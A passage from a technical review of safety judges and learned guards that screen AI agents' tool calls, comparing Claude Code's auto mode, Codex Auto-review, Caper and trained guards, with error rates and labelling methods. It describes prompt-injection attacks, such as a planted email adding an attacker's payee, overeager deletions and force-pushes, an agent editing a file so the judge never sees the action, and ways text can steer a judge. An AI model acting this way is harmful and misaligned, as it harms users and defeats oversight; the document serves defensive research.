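After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode hands over to the user, or ends the run if there is no user to ask. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, so it does fairly little harm.

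### The evidence behind the error rates

In March 2026 Anthropic published results on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Cases | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Safe calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Unsafe calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Unsafe calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

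The false-positive rate comes from a large sample of 10,000 calls. The first stage flags about 850 of them, and the second clears all but about 40. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

The 52 actions also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. Overeager actions that nobody noticed can't be in the set, and those may be harder for the judge to catch too.

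Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many of the requests were vague about scope, and the targets the user had authorised sat next to others with very similar names. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 81%.

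Two problems contribute to that figure. In 51 of the misses, the agent edited a file inside the project, so the judge never saw the action. This happened mostly when the agent couldn't find the command it expected and instead changed the file that listed the stored objects. Anthropic now excludes certain protected paths from automatic approval, but an operator would have to check that files like this one are among them. Of the 160 actions the judge did see, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (32%). Because it made both kinds of error, changing its threshold would not fix the problem.

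Ji and colleagues stress that their result doesn't contradict the 17%, because they designed every task to test the limits of what the user had authorised. Their labels also depend on another model, Claude Opus, which agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Even so, the judge's errors depend heavily on how precisely users phrase their requests. In the invoice example, "pay this month's invoices" is fairly precise, whereas "sort out the supplier accounts" could seem to authorise the deletion.

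### Codex's reviewer reads more and runs less often

OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar judge called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and the judge runs only when the agent asks to do something outside it, such as contact a website or edit a file elsewhere on the machine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the judge approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

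In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the judge is a second Codex agent, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with low reasoning effort at the time of writing. It reads much more than its counterpart in Claude Code. Its input includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. The input leaves out only the agent's hidden reasoning. The judge can also look things up with read-only commands, though it rarely does. It returns a decision and a rationale, and the harness interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

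Trębacz and colleagues report that the judge denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases. The second figure covers only attacks that run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletion and data tampering are included, although the team considers many of those misses too minor to block. The team doesn't give the number of cases behind any of these rates. It also reports that, in real traffic, the judge approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. That is a weak test of false alarms, because users approve almost everything, including some requests the judge ought to deny.

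Anthropic commissioned a comparison of the two products, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models with permission checks off. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, and the test provides very little evidence about how good its judge is. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review, compared with 19.03% without the reviewer or the sandbox, so the Codex safeguards stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded.

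### The invoice cases with and without tool results

Claude Code's judge reads the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results because that is where an attacker's text enters, and removes the agent's own messages because the agent could argue the judge into a bad decision. An agent might claim, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The two views would probably work out like this for the invoice assistant:

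| Case | Judge reads only the request and the calls | Judge also reads tool results and the agent's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Clean payment | The transfers look plausible, but the judge can't check the account numbers | The judge can match every account to an invoice |
| Ignored injection | The judge's view is the same as for the clean payment, so the planted text can't cause a false alarm | The accounts match, but the planted text may lead the judge to block a good payment |
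| Followed injection | The attacker's transfer looks like the others, and the judge probably allows it | The judge can see that the account comes from an instruction in an email, but that email may also contain an argument aimed at the judge |
| Unasked deletion | Deleting records doesn't fit a request to pay invoices, and the judge should block it | The judge has the same grounds to block, but also reads the agent's claim that the records were duplicates |

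The restricted view works well for the deletion and for the injection the agent ignored. For the injection the agent followed, nothing in the judge's input distinguishes the fraudulent transfer from a genuine one, so no policy could make the judge block one and allow the other.

Anthropic defends the restricted view by arguing that the judge rarely needs the missing text. In its example, an agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's passwords to a web address. The judge never sees the file, but it can still tell that the user didn't want passwords sent to an outside address. This argument holds when the attacker wants something unrelated to the task, but not when the attacker wants one more action of the kind the user asked for, such as an extra payment among the month's payments. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the judge can't tell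 whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

When Anthropic also showed the judge the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on overeager actions, possibly because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Showing the judge only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Anthropic gives no figures for these comparisons. If the test set was the 52 real cases, a difference of two or three verdicts could be chance. Tool results also help least with overeager actions, as the deletion shows.

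Even when tool results are removed, other text can still influence the judge. The agent writes the tool calls, and a shell command can contain a comment that justifies it. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, an unofficial description, the judge also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions, so an attacker who can edit that file could address the judge directly. The user's messages carry the most weight. For *Ajar* (2026), researchers put an instruction in the system prompt to make Claude Code propose calls of their choice, and recorded which ones auto mode blocked. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. This mostly follows from the design, since the user is the one who can authorise actions, but a user who pastes in a malicious email could authorise the attack by accident.

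Subagents create the same problem inside the system. The main agent's instruction looks like a user's message to a subagent, so anything the main agent orders seems authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when the main agent hands over a task, and again on the subagent's actions before the subagent returns its results.

### Facts the harness can check for itself

An operator can also give the judge evidence that neither the agent nor an attacker wrote. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper that does this. It runs each proposed shell command in a sandbox with no network access, records what the command does, and gives the judge a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the judge approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

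They tested it on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. GPT-5.6 Luna served as the judge in all of these conditions:

| What the judge reads | Dangerous tasks that end in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full dialogue, including tool results | 17.6% | 61.8% |
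| The full dialogue and a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The full dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The command and the observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |

More transcript made the judge stricter but no better at telling the dangerous tasks from the safe ones. When it was given the observed effects, it separated them almost perfectly. The tasks exaggerate this benefit, because Wu and colleagues made the two tasks in each pair identical except for the tool's code, which the judge wasn't guaranteed to see. The last two rows also give Anthropic some support, since the judge allowed less harm when it didn't read the dialogue, although the difference is only 7 tasks out of 102.

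They also ran auto mode on these tasks inside Claude Code, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's judge model, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. That fell to 6.9% when Caper replaced auto mode as the approval step, with the same two models. On a more varied set of 682 coding tasks from the SABER benchmark, Caper lowered the rate from 14.8% to 10.0%.

No sandbox can try out a bank transfer and then undo it. For the invoice assistant, the harness could instead look up each account number in the supplier records and tell the judge whether it is on file. The judge would then have grounds to block the attacker's transfer without reading the attacker's email. Anthropic now gives its judge similar context, including whether a code repository is public or private before the agent sends code there, and which changes are unsaved before the agent discards any. After Anthropic added such context,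 the safety company Apollo Research reran its earlier attacks and added new ones that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Even a factual report can contain hostile text, for example in the contents of a changed file, and Wu and colleagues haven't tested Caper against an attacker who tries this.

### Refusals, wording and missing probabilities

A judge may refuse to assess a transcript full of stolen passwords or attack code, because developers train general-purpose models to decline harmful requests and the transcript can look like one. The harness then gets no verdict. This would be a particular problem for the penetration-testing agents in the ScopeJudge study, whose legitimate work consists of attacks. Treating a refusal as "allow" lets through some of the most dangerous calls, while treating it as "block" produces false alarms. Claude Code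 takes the second approach, blocking the call if the judge's answer is malformed or never arrives, according to the unofficial analysis *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*. Codex reports timeouts to the agent separately and notes that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe.

Published scores depend on this choice too. If researchers drop unusable answers before they calculate accuracy, a judge that often refuses can still score very well. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), a test of whether guards respect what a user has authorised, keeps such answers in the totals. PolicyGuard, one of the models tested, gave an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs. It hit its limit of four output tokens every time, so the cause was probably the format and not a refusal, but in either case the harness would have no usable verdict.

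Judges are also sensitive to the wording of their prompts. The two stages of auto mode use the same model, policy and transcript, and their inputs differ only in the final instruction. Changing that instruction lowers the false-positive rate on ordinary calls from 8.5% to 0.4%. Part of the drop comes from letting the model reason before it decides, so the wording alone may matter less than these figures suggest. An operator who edits a prompt, or whose vendor replaces the model behind it, should measure the error rates again.

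The third weakness is that operators often can't adjust a judge's threshold as they can a learned guard's. Many commercial interfaces return a judge's text but not the probabilities of its tokens, which leaves the operator with one pair of error rates per prompt. There are a few partial remedies:

- The prompt can ask for a confidence figure. Caper's judge gives one with each decision, but a number that a model writes down may be poorly calibrated.
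- The operator can ask the same question $n$ times and count the votes to block. This gives $n+1$ possible scores at $n$ times the cost, and helps only if the answers vary.
- The operator can write a strict and a lenient version of the prompt, as auto mode does for its two stages.

Access to the probabilities wouldn't always solve the problem. When a judge reasons before it answers, the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge outputs it, so most of its scores will probably be close to 0 or 1, as with TS-Guard.

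### Guards that apply any policy, and copies of a judge

Two kinds of model fall between learned guards and judges. Policy-following guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and the academic model DynaGuard, are learned guards that apply whatever written policy the prompt contains. Distilled guards are small models trained to reproduce a judge's verdicts.

| | General judge | Policy-following guard | Distilled guard |
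|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | In the prompt | In the prompt | In the weights |
| Safety training for the decision | None specific to the task | Labelled cases under written policies | The judge's verdicts |
| To change a rule | Edit the prompt | Edit the prompt | Relabel examples and retrain |
| Token probabilities | Often unavailable | Available if the operator runs the model | Available if the operator runs the model |
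| Likely weak point | Refusals, sensitivity to wording | Policies or inputs unlike those in training | The judge's own mistakes |

A policy-following guard thus has a judge's flexibility, and its training should make refusals and malformed answers rarer, but that training doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* includes 24 linked pairs of cases and counts how often a model gets both cases in a pair right. A policy-following guard that the paper calls Safeguard did so for 20 pairs. Without any such training, the general model Qwen3.5-27B did so for 23, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B for only 4. With so few pairs, the gap between 20 and 23 means little, but the underlying model's general ability seems to matter at least as much as training on policies.

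*Shall We Approve?* also shows that models given the same written policy can differ widely in how strictly they screen. Wu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b the same policy text as their own judge, along with only the request and the command. It blocked 15.7% of the safe twins. GPT-5.6 Luna, given the same policy and inputs, blocked about 56%, a figure implied by the published rates for each type of tool. An operator who moves an unchanged policy from one model to another may therefore get a very different number of false alarms.

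Developers can distil a prompted judge into a small model by training it on the judge's verdicts, using the same loss as AgentDoG. The small model is faster and gives a score with an adjustable threshold, but its policy is fixed in its weights. It also learns the judge's errors. If the judge accepts "clean up the PR" as consent to a force-push, the small model will tend to do so too, and the loss doesn't penalise this. Runs that the judge refuses to read get no label, so unless someone labels them by hand, the small model gets the least training on some of the most harmful material.

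## What labelled data each one needs

Before training a learned guard, developers have to decide whether each label describes a whole run, a single step, or the source of the risk.

Suppose the invoice assistant follows the planted instruction in five steps, shown in the table below. ATBench would give the entire run one label, "unsafe". Newer schemes label the steps. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks only the first hazardous step, meaning the earliest proposed action that would cause concrete harm if it ran. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), in *AgentDrift*, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs, label each of 71,024 steps by its role in an attack. *StepSafe* (2026) locates the first visible sign of trouble, the safety boundary and the last action that a screen could still prevent, and converts these into instructions to continue, ask or stop. The schemes would probably label the run like this:

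| Step | DreamGuard | AgentDrift | StepSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the genuine invoices | Not hazardous | Benign | Continue |
| Opens the attacker's email | Not hazardous | Injection point | Continue |
| Adds the attacker's account as a payee | Not yet hazardous | Hijacked | Ask |
| Transfers money to that account | First hazard | Hijacked | Stop |
| Pays the genuine invoices | After the hazard | Benign | Too late to earn credit |

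At the third step, a guard trained on DreamGuard's labels would learn to allow the new payee, one trained on AgentDrift's would learn to flag it, and one trained on StepSafe's would learn to ask a person. If a developer instead cut the run into prefixes and gave each prefix the whole run's label, the guard would learn that opening a genuine invoice is unsafe.

Results from Zheng and colleagues suggest that training on run labels can make a guard worse at screening single calls. AgentDoG, which was trained on run labels, had a higher average F1 than its base model on three sets of finished runs (77.8% against 63.3%) but a lower one on two sets of proposed calls (61.1% against 69.2%). Its published scores on the AgentDojo calls imply that it flagged about 65% of the safe ones. The prompt may also have contributed, because AgentDoG used its own, which its developers wrote for finished runs.

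A risk-source label identifies the cause of a risk but not what the agent did, so a guard trained only on this label becomes an injection detector.

### Two kinds of safe run

Li and colleagues made the safe runs in ATBench either by having the generator remove the risk or by having the agent resist it or handle it correctly. All of these runs are labelled only "safe", so a researcher can't use the labels to measure separately how often a guard flags clean payments and how often it flags runs where the agent ignored an injection. In the earlier invented example, those rates were 2% and 50%, and they called for very different fixes.

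The mixture also affects training. If nearly all safe runs contain no planted text, then planted text alone is a good predictor of "unsafe", and the guard will tend to flag every run in which the agent ignored an injection. If nearly all safe runs show an agent resisting an attack, the guard has few examples of ordinary work to learn from.

AgentDrift separates these cases. It has 4,000 benign runs, 5,536 successful attacks, 1,500 attacks that the agent resisted, and 1,500 "hard negatives", in which legitimate content resembles an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) used it to train *DriftNet*, a small detector that labels every step. For comparison, they also trained a crude classifier on features such as suspicious keywords and outside recipients. It flagged 9% of benign runs and 17% of runs with a resisted attack. DriftNet flagged 8 of 525 benign runs (1.5%) and none of the 218 runs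 with a resisted attack.

The separate label for resisted attacks probably helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect because DriftNet is also a much more capable model. The data is also flawed because each run takes place in a fictional world with its own company and contacts, and a lookup table based only on the world can tell attacked runs from the rest with 86.9% accuracy. DriftNet could have learned to identify some attacked runs by recognising names.

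### Where labels come from

Human annotation is the most direct method. Zheng and colleagues read 100 runs from an Nvidia dataset and labelled them by what the agent did: 25 had no attack, 25 had an attack but no unsafe action, and 50 had an unsafe action. Annotation takes time, and because real unsafe runs are rare, someone who reads ordinary logs will mostly produce "safe" labels.

A developer can get unsafe examples faster by inserting faults into clean runs, for instance by changing the account number in a genuine payment and labelling that step unsafe. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe TraceSafe, a test set built this way, with exactly one step altered in each recorded run. The developer knows exactly where the fault is, but the rest of the record still reflects the original step. If the bank's confirmation shows the old account number, a guard could learn to look for that mismatch,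 which wouldn't exist in a real attack.

Synthetic generation avoids that problem by writing the whole run to a plan, with the label fixed in advance. The remaining option is to run a real agent on the tasks and have a person or a model label its actions afterwards. This gives more natural behaviour, but the right label isn't known beforehand and has to be worked out from the record.

### ATBench and its human audit

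Li and colleagues built ATBench with the same general method as AgentDoG's training data, using a planner, simulated tools and a taxonomy of risks. It has 2,084 available tools, and its runs average about nine turns. It includes safe and unsafe versions built from the same scenario, so that a run's topic doesn't reveal its label.

Some of the runs have a delayed trigger. The planner divides these runs into a setup episode and a later exploit episode that depends on something established in the setup. For example, the invoice assistant might save a supplier's new bank details from an early email. Several turns later, the user asks it to pay that supplier. Nothing suspicious happens at that moment, so the guard has to trace the account number back to the email. In the safe version, the bank details are still there, but the agent checks them or refuses to use them.

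After automatic filtering, five of the researchers audited all 1,000 runs. Two people independently reviewed each run and its labels, and a third settled disagreements. They changed only 5 of the safe or unsafe verdicts, but changed 165 of the finer labels, which name the risk source, failure mode and harm, across 129 unsafe runs.

The low number of corrected verdicts is reassuring, but reviewers who see a proposed label may accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves. A second study by the same group supports this concern. Three people labelled 50 of the unsafe runs from scratch, and on failure modes they disagreed with the final audited label 33% of the time. The audit had changed only about 13% of those labels. Much of the difference probably comes from overlapping categories, since agreement on risk source and harm was higher, at about 85% each. The study used only unsafe runs, so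 it doesn't measure how often people would disagree about whether a run is safe.

The generator also produced 2,000 new runs for training. Fine-tuning on them raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy at naming the risk source on ATBench from 6.6% to 32.2%, and its accuracy on R-Judge from 81.0% to 87.6%. R-Judge consists of records of real agent interactions that other researchers collected and labelled, so the gain there suggests that a few thousand synthetic labelled runs can teach a small model something that holds outside the generator's own data.

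### StepGuard's matched branches

Zheng and colleagues wanted labels for individual steps, in much larger numbers than people could write by hand. Their generator, StepGen, produces the runs in groups of four:

1. A planner chooses a risk and between 8 and 15 tools, then writes a plan with a single "anchor", the first unsafe action. A simulator plays out the plan to produce an unsafe run.
2. StepGen returns to the point just before the anchor and writes two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses to go on. In the other, it recognises the risk and finishes the task safely, for instance by paying only the genuine invoices.
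3. It separately writes a harmless task that uses the same tools.
4. A model labels each action safe or unsafe and explains why.

Three of the four runs are identical up to the anchor. A guard can't tell them apart by the poisoned email or the choice of tools, so it has to classify them by what the agent does next. It learns from the harmless task that a bank transfer isn't suspicious in itself.

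In both safe continuations, the agent says it has noticed the risk. This is a weakness because the guard could learn to rely on that statement, and a real agent that ignores a planted instruction may carry on without mentioning it.

StepGen discards most of what it generates. In a batch of 5,250 groups about indirect injections, rule-based checks removed 202. A model then scored the rest for plausibility and correct labelling and removed about two thirds of them, which left 1,630. Across all batches, the generator kept 10,815 records, 63% of them about indirect injection. None of the eight risk sources counted in this pool is the agent's own faulty reasoning, so examples like the unasked deletion may be rare in the training data.

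StepGuard itself trained on 7,000 of these records, half of them single steps and half whole runs. Zheng and colleagues measured what each part of the data contributed by training versions with and without it on the same number of examples:

- Labels on prefixes raised average accuracy on three sets of finished runs from 80.4% to 83.8%. Step labels therefore helped even when the guard had to judge a whole run.
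- Harmless tasks with the same tools raised F1 from 69.2% to 75.2% on a set of calls in which the user's own request may be harmful.
- Broad coverage of risk sources mattered less than one might expect. A version trained on only two of ATBench's eight risk sources reached 74.9% accuracy on the other six. With all eight in the training data, accuracy on those six was 76.8%, and without any training it was 49.6%.

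A caveat to the last result is that StepGen samples its tools and risks the way ATBench does, so even the unfamiliar risks appeared in a familiar kind of run.

Equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels didn't produce equal error rates. After supervised fine-tuning on a balanced set, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore changed the reinforcement learning stage so that the class with lower accuracy counts for more. With $\Delta$ for the accuracy on safe examples minus the accuracy on unsafe ones, the weights are

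$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + \lambda \max(\Delta, 0).$$

The method sets $\lambda$ to 2. If the guard gets 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe examples right, $\Delta$ is −0.2, and safe examples count about 1.4 times as much as unsafe ones. The actual method also ignores very small gaps and limits the weights. The final guard got 78.4% of safe examples and 86.4% of unsafe ones right.

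Most of the remaining false alarms are of the kinds that the matched runs should have prevented. Zheng and colleagues read all 307 and found that 134 were ordinary uses of a sensitive tool and 79 were cases in which the agent had handled a risk safely. These two kinds make up 69% of the false alarms, so the matched runs evidently reduce such mistakes but don't eliminate them.

### BraveGuard's mined threats

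A generator with a fixed list of risks can't produce attacks that were unknown when the list was written. *BraveGuard* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by building the list from recent research. Its system collected 110 papers and extracted 32 attack methods and 28 categories of risk. It then used these to write 7,308 tasks, spread almost evenly over the categories.

Each task breaks a malicious goal into a few requests that look routine individually, so the goal is clear only from the full sequence. In one example, a user steals secrets by first asking for a list of files that contain them, supposedly for a security audit. The user then asks for a script to read the files, has the contents encoded "to prevent corruption", and finally has the agent send them to an outside server.

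The open-source agent OpenClaw then attempted the tasks, so the runs record an agent's real actions. Each run got one safe or unsafe label, along with a risk category and a rationale that training didn't use. Feng and colleagues don't say how many runs they trained on, who or what assigned the labels, or whether anyone checked them by hand.

Every task has a malicious goal, so the safe runs are those in which the agent refused, failed or stopped. The training data seems to contain nothing like the clean invoice payment, which could make the guard prone to false alarms on ordinary work.

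The system also learns from its mistakes. It tests the guard on a held-out portion of its own runs, looks for patterns in the errors, and writes new tasks to fill the gaps. Feng and colleagues added the components one at a time, using Qwen3Guard-8B as the base model and runs from an OpenClaw agent powered by GPT-5.5 as the test:

| Training data | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No BraveGuard training | 26.2% | 1.0% |
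| Tasks from a fixed taxonomy | 58.3% | 61.5% |
| Tasks from a mined taxonomy | 74.8% | 79.6% |
| Mined taxonomy with error-driven rounds | 83.7% | 91.3% |

Training on agent runs clearly helped a content guard that had caught almost nothing. The value of mining and of the extra rounds is harder to judge. The published scores imply a test set of 263 runs, 195 of them unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would be 74.1% accurate. The version with the mined taxonomy is barely more accurate than that. The scores in the two middle rows don't fit those counts, so they may come from different test data. The paper also doesn't give the number of training runs behind each row, so some of the improvement could come from having more data.

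The full version wrongly flagged 26 of the 68 safe runs (38%). This is consistent with the concern about missing ordinary work, although the sample is small and the safe runs also come from attack tasks.

### Do judges need labels?

Some argue that a judge can be used straight away, without labelled data, because its model is already trained and a written policy defines what to block.

A learned classifier needs labelled cases for training. Developers can write a policy for an LLM judge without any, but they need labelled cases to tell which of two versions works better. The error rates can differ widely, as they do between the two stages of auto mode.

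An operator who chooses the prompt with the best score needs fresh cases to measure how good it is, because that score may be partly luck. Suppose the operator tries 20 prompts on 52 unsafe cases, and each prompt has a true miss rate of 17%. A typical prompt will miss about 9 cases, but if the errors are independent, the luckiest will miss only about 4 and appear to have a miss rate of 8%.

If the judge gives a usable score, the operator also needs safe cases to set the threshold, as with a learned guard. These are easy to collect, because when only one call in a thousand is unsafe, a random sample of ordinary traffic contains almost only safe calls. But the operator can't use such a sample to measure how many unsafe calls get through.

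Estimating the miss rate takes unsafe cases, and more of them than one might think. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent unsafe cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. To show a miss rate below 1%, an operator needs about 300 unsafe cases with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 475 cases, and two raise it to about 630. Even a perfect score on Anthropic's 52 overeager actions would have shown only that the miss rate was below about 6%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so DriftNet's zero flags on 218 resisted attacks are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.4%.

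Finding 300 unsafe cases can be the hard part. At the 7.7% base rate of the ScopeJudge data, someone would have to label about 3,900 randomly chosen calls. If only one call in a thousand were unsafe, they would have to label about 300,000. Labelling only the calls that the judge flags would take much less work, but it wouldn't find the unsafe calls that the judge missed.

Most operators will have to construct unsafe cases, and these are rarely independent. Take 300 cases made from 30 attack templates with 10 variants each. If $\rho$ is the correlation between results on variants of the same template, and each template has $m$ variants, the effective number of cases is roughly

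$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 cases provide about as much information as 55 independent ones, so a perfect score shows only that the miss rate is below about 5%. An operator who wants separate assurance for injections and for overeager actions also needs enough cases of each.

A learned guard needs these test cases as well as training data, but the training data doesn't have to be large or expensive. TS-Guard used about 2,200 labelled calls, StepGuard used 7,000 records and AgentDoG 1.5 used about 1,000 examples, and models generated or labelled much of that material. The reliable test labels probably cost more, and an operator who uses a judge still needs them.

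### When a model labels the training data

Model-made labels will contain errors, and whether the guard learns to repeat them depends mostly on whether they follow a pattern. If a judge mislabels 10% of cases at random, a guard that minimises the usual loss will, with enough data, learn to give unsafe cases a probability of about 0.9 of being unsafe and safe cases about 0.1. These probabilities will be slightly off, but every verdict will still be right at a threshold of 0.5.

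Systematic errors, such as a judge's habit of reading consent into vague requests, don't average out in this way, and the guard inherits them.

Testing can't reveal the problem when the same judge also labels the test set. Suppose the screen in the first section's invented example is a judge, and a guard learns to reproduce all its verdicts. The guard would have 100% recall and precision against the judge's labels, but its true recall would still be 80% and its true precision 40%.

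StepSafe runs this risk because GPT-5.6 Luna produces both its step labels for training and the step-level targets for its evaluation. Luna works from the run labels that came with the public test sets, which limits its errors about whether a run is unsafe. But if it consistently places the safety boundary one step too late, a guard that learns the same error will get a perfect timing score. When Luna can't find support for a run's published label, the run counts toward the classification test but not the timing measures, so the timing results leave out runs that may be among the hardest to interpret.

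A labelling model has an advantage over a judge that works as a gate because it can read the finished run. It might see a bank's fraud warning that arrived after a transfer and label the transfer correctly, where the gate would have had to guess. A guard trained on such labels could become better than the judge that made them. But it could also learn to guess, because some of the evidence behind the labels isn't in the prefix it will see.

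Labels from generators are based on better information still, because the generator places the risk in the run. These labels are typically wrong when a run departs from the plan. Pinjari and Saint-Germain examined the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed and found that in 9 of them, the step labelled as the injection point contained no readable instruction. The generator had apparently failed to write the planned attack. These 9 are about 0.5% of all test runs, close to the 0.4% label error estimated by the hand audit of AgentDrift. The true error rate could be higher, since Pinjari and Saint-Germain closely read only the runs that DriftNet got wrong.

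Wrong labels can do extra damage in a system like BraveGuard's, which counts every disagreement between the guard and the label as the guard's mistake. If the label is wrong and the guard is right, the next round will produce more examples that train the guard to give the wrong answer.

Human review can catch the judge's mistakes, but a small random sample often misses them. In the invoice example, the 8 cases the judge missed are all deletions nobody asked for. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 runs has about a 43% chance of including none of them. Checking every run that contains a deletion would find all 8. Reviewing cases where two different models disagree also helps, although it won't reveal mistakes that both make.

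The hand audit of 1,200 AgentDrift runs showed that a model alone isn't enough to label the data. The judge that screened the runs had misjudged legitimate content that resembled attacks, and a guard trained on its verdicts would have learned the same mistakes. Where a dataset has no reliable step labels, DreamGuard's developers have GPT-5.1 propose the first hazardous step. Two people then review each proposal independently, and a further decision settles any disagreement.

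StepGen's filter runs on GLM-5.1, the same model that planned, wrote and labelled the runs, so it may discard good examples and keep bad ones when the model misjudges them. Reviewers can correct the runs that are kept, but they can't recover the discarded ones. The best protection is a test whose labels come from another source. StepGuard was right on 82% of the 100 Nvidia runs that people had labelled, so it had learned a good deal from the model-made labels. It missed 6 of the 50 unsafe runs, which puts its true miss rate on such runs anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

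## Accuracy on unsafe actions

Researchers who compare learned guards with judges on the same agent runs have reached opposite conclusions. *TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that general-purpose models consistently beat specialised guardrails, whereas Feng and colleagues found that their BraveGuard models usually beat every judge they tried. Both findings can be right because the studies tested different guards, judges and kinds of harm, and the share of unsafe runs differed.

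Most of the false-positive rates below are calculated from the published scores and class sizes, so they may be off by a fraction of a percentage point.

### Content guards on agent runs

Chen and colleagues tested 13 general models and 7 guardrails on more than 1,000 recorded runs. The runs cover 12 categories of risk. Some are security threats, such as prompt injection and privacy leaks, and others are operational failures, such as hallucinations and calls that don't fit a tool's interface.

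A model's success at this task correlated strongly (0.79) with its scores on structured-data benchmarks, which test skills such as reading JSON, the format agents usually use for tool calls. The correlation with resistance to jailbreaks was close to zero. This makes sense, since a guard that can't identify which field of a payment holds the account number is unlikely to judge the payment correctly.

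The correlation doesn't show that teaching a guard to read JSON would make it better at spotting danger. Some of the 12 risks are errors in structured data, so the test partly measures that skill directly, and newer models tend to be better at many things at once. The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 0.9 if it covers all 20 models. However, Chen and colleagues found that a model's architecture mattered more than its size, so scale alone doesn't explain the results.

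They also found that detection improved later in a run, when the models could rely more on what the agent had done and less on the descriptions of its tools.

Results in *AgentDoG* show that content guards can miss most unsafe runs. On 500 ATBench runs, half of them unsafe, Llama Guard 3 caught 6.8% of the unsafe runs and Qwen3Guard caught 10.8%, and neither flagged any safe runs. PolyGuard, another content guard, caught 87.6% but also flagged 40% of the safe runs.

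### AgentDoG against strong judges

Trajectory guards do much better on the same 500 runs:

| Screen | Type | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | Trajectory guard | 95.6% | 10.0% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen2.5-7B | Trajectory guard | 95.6% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Judge | 97.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Judge | 80.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | Judge | 69.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Judge | 52.0% | 0.8% |
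| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge | 39.2% | 20.4% |

The two Qwen2.5-7B rows show the effect of training most clearly, because the guard and the judge started from the same model. On ATBench, training raised recall from 39% to 96% and left the false-positive rate almost unchanged. On R-Judge, whose records other researchers collected, recall rose from 57% to 97% and the false-positive rate fell from about 19% to about 15%.

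The comparison with strong judges is much closer. AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B caught 239 of the 250 unsafe runs with 25 false alarms, while GPT-5.2 caught 244 with 44 false alarms. An operator could prefer either, depending on how harmful a missed attack would be.

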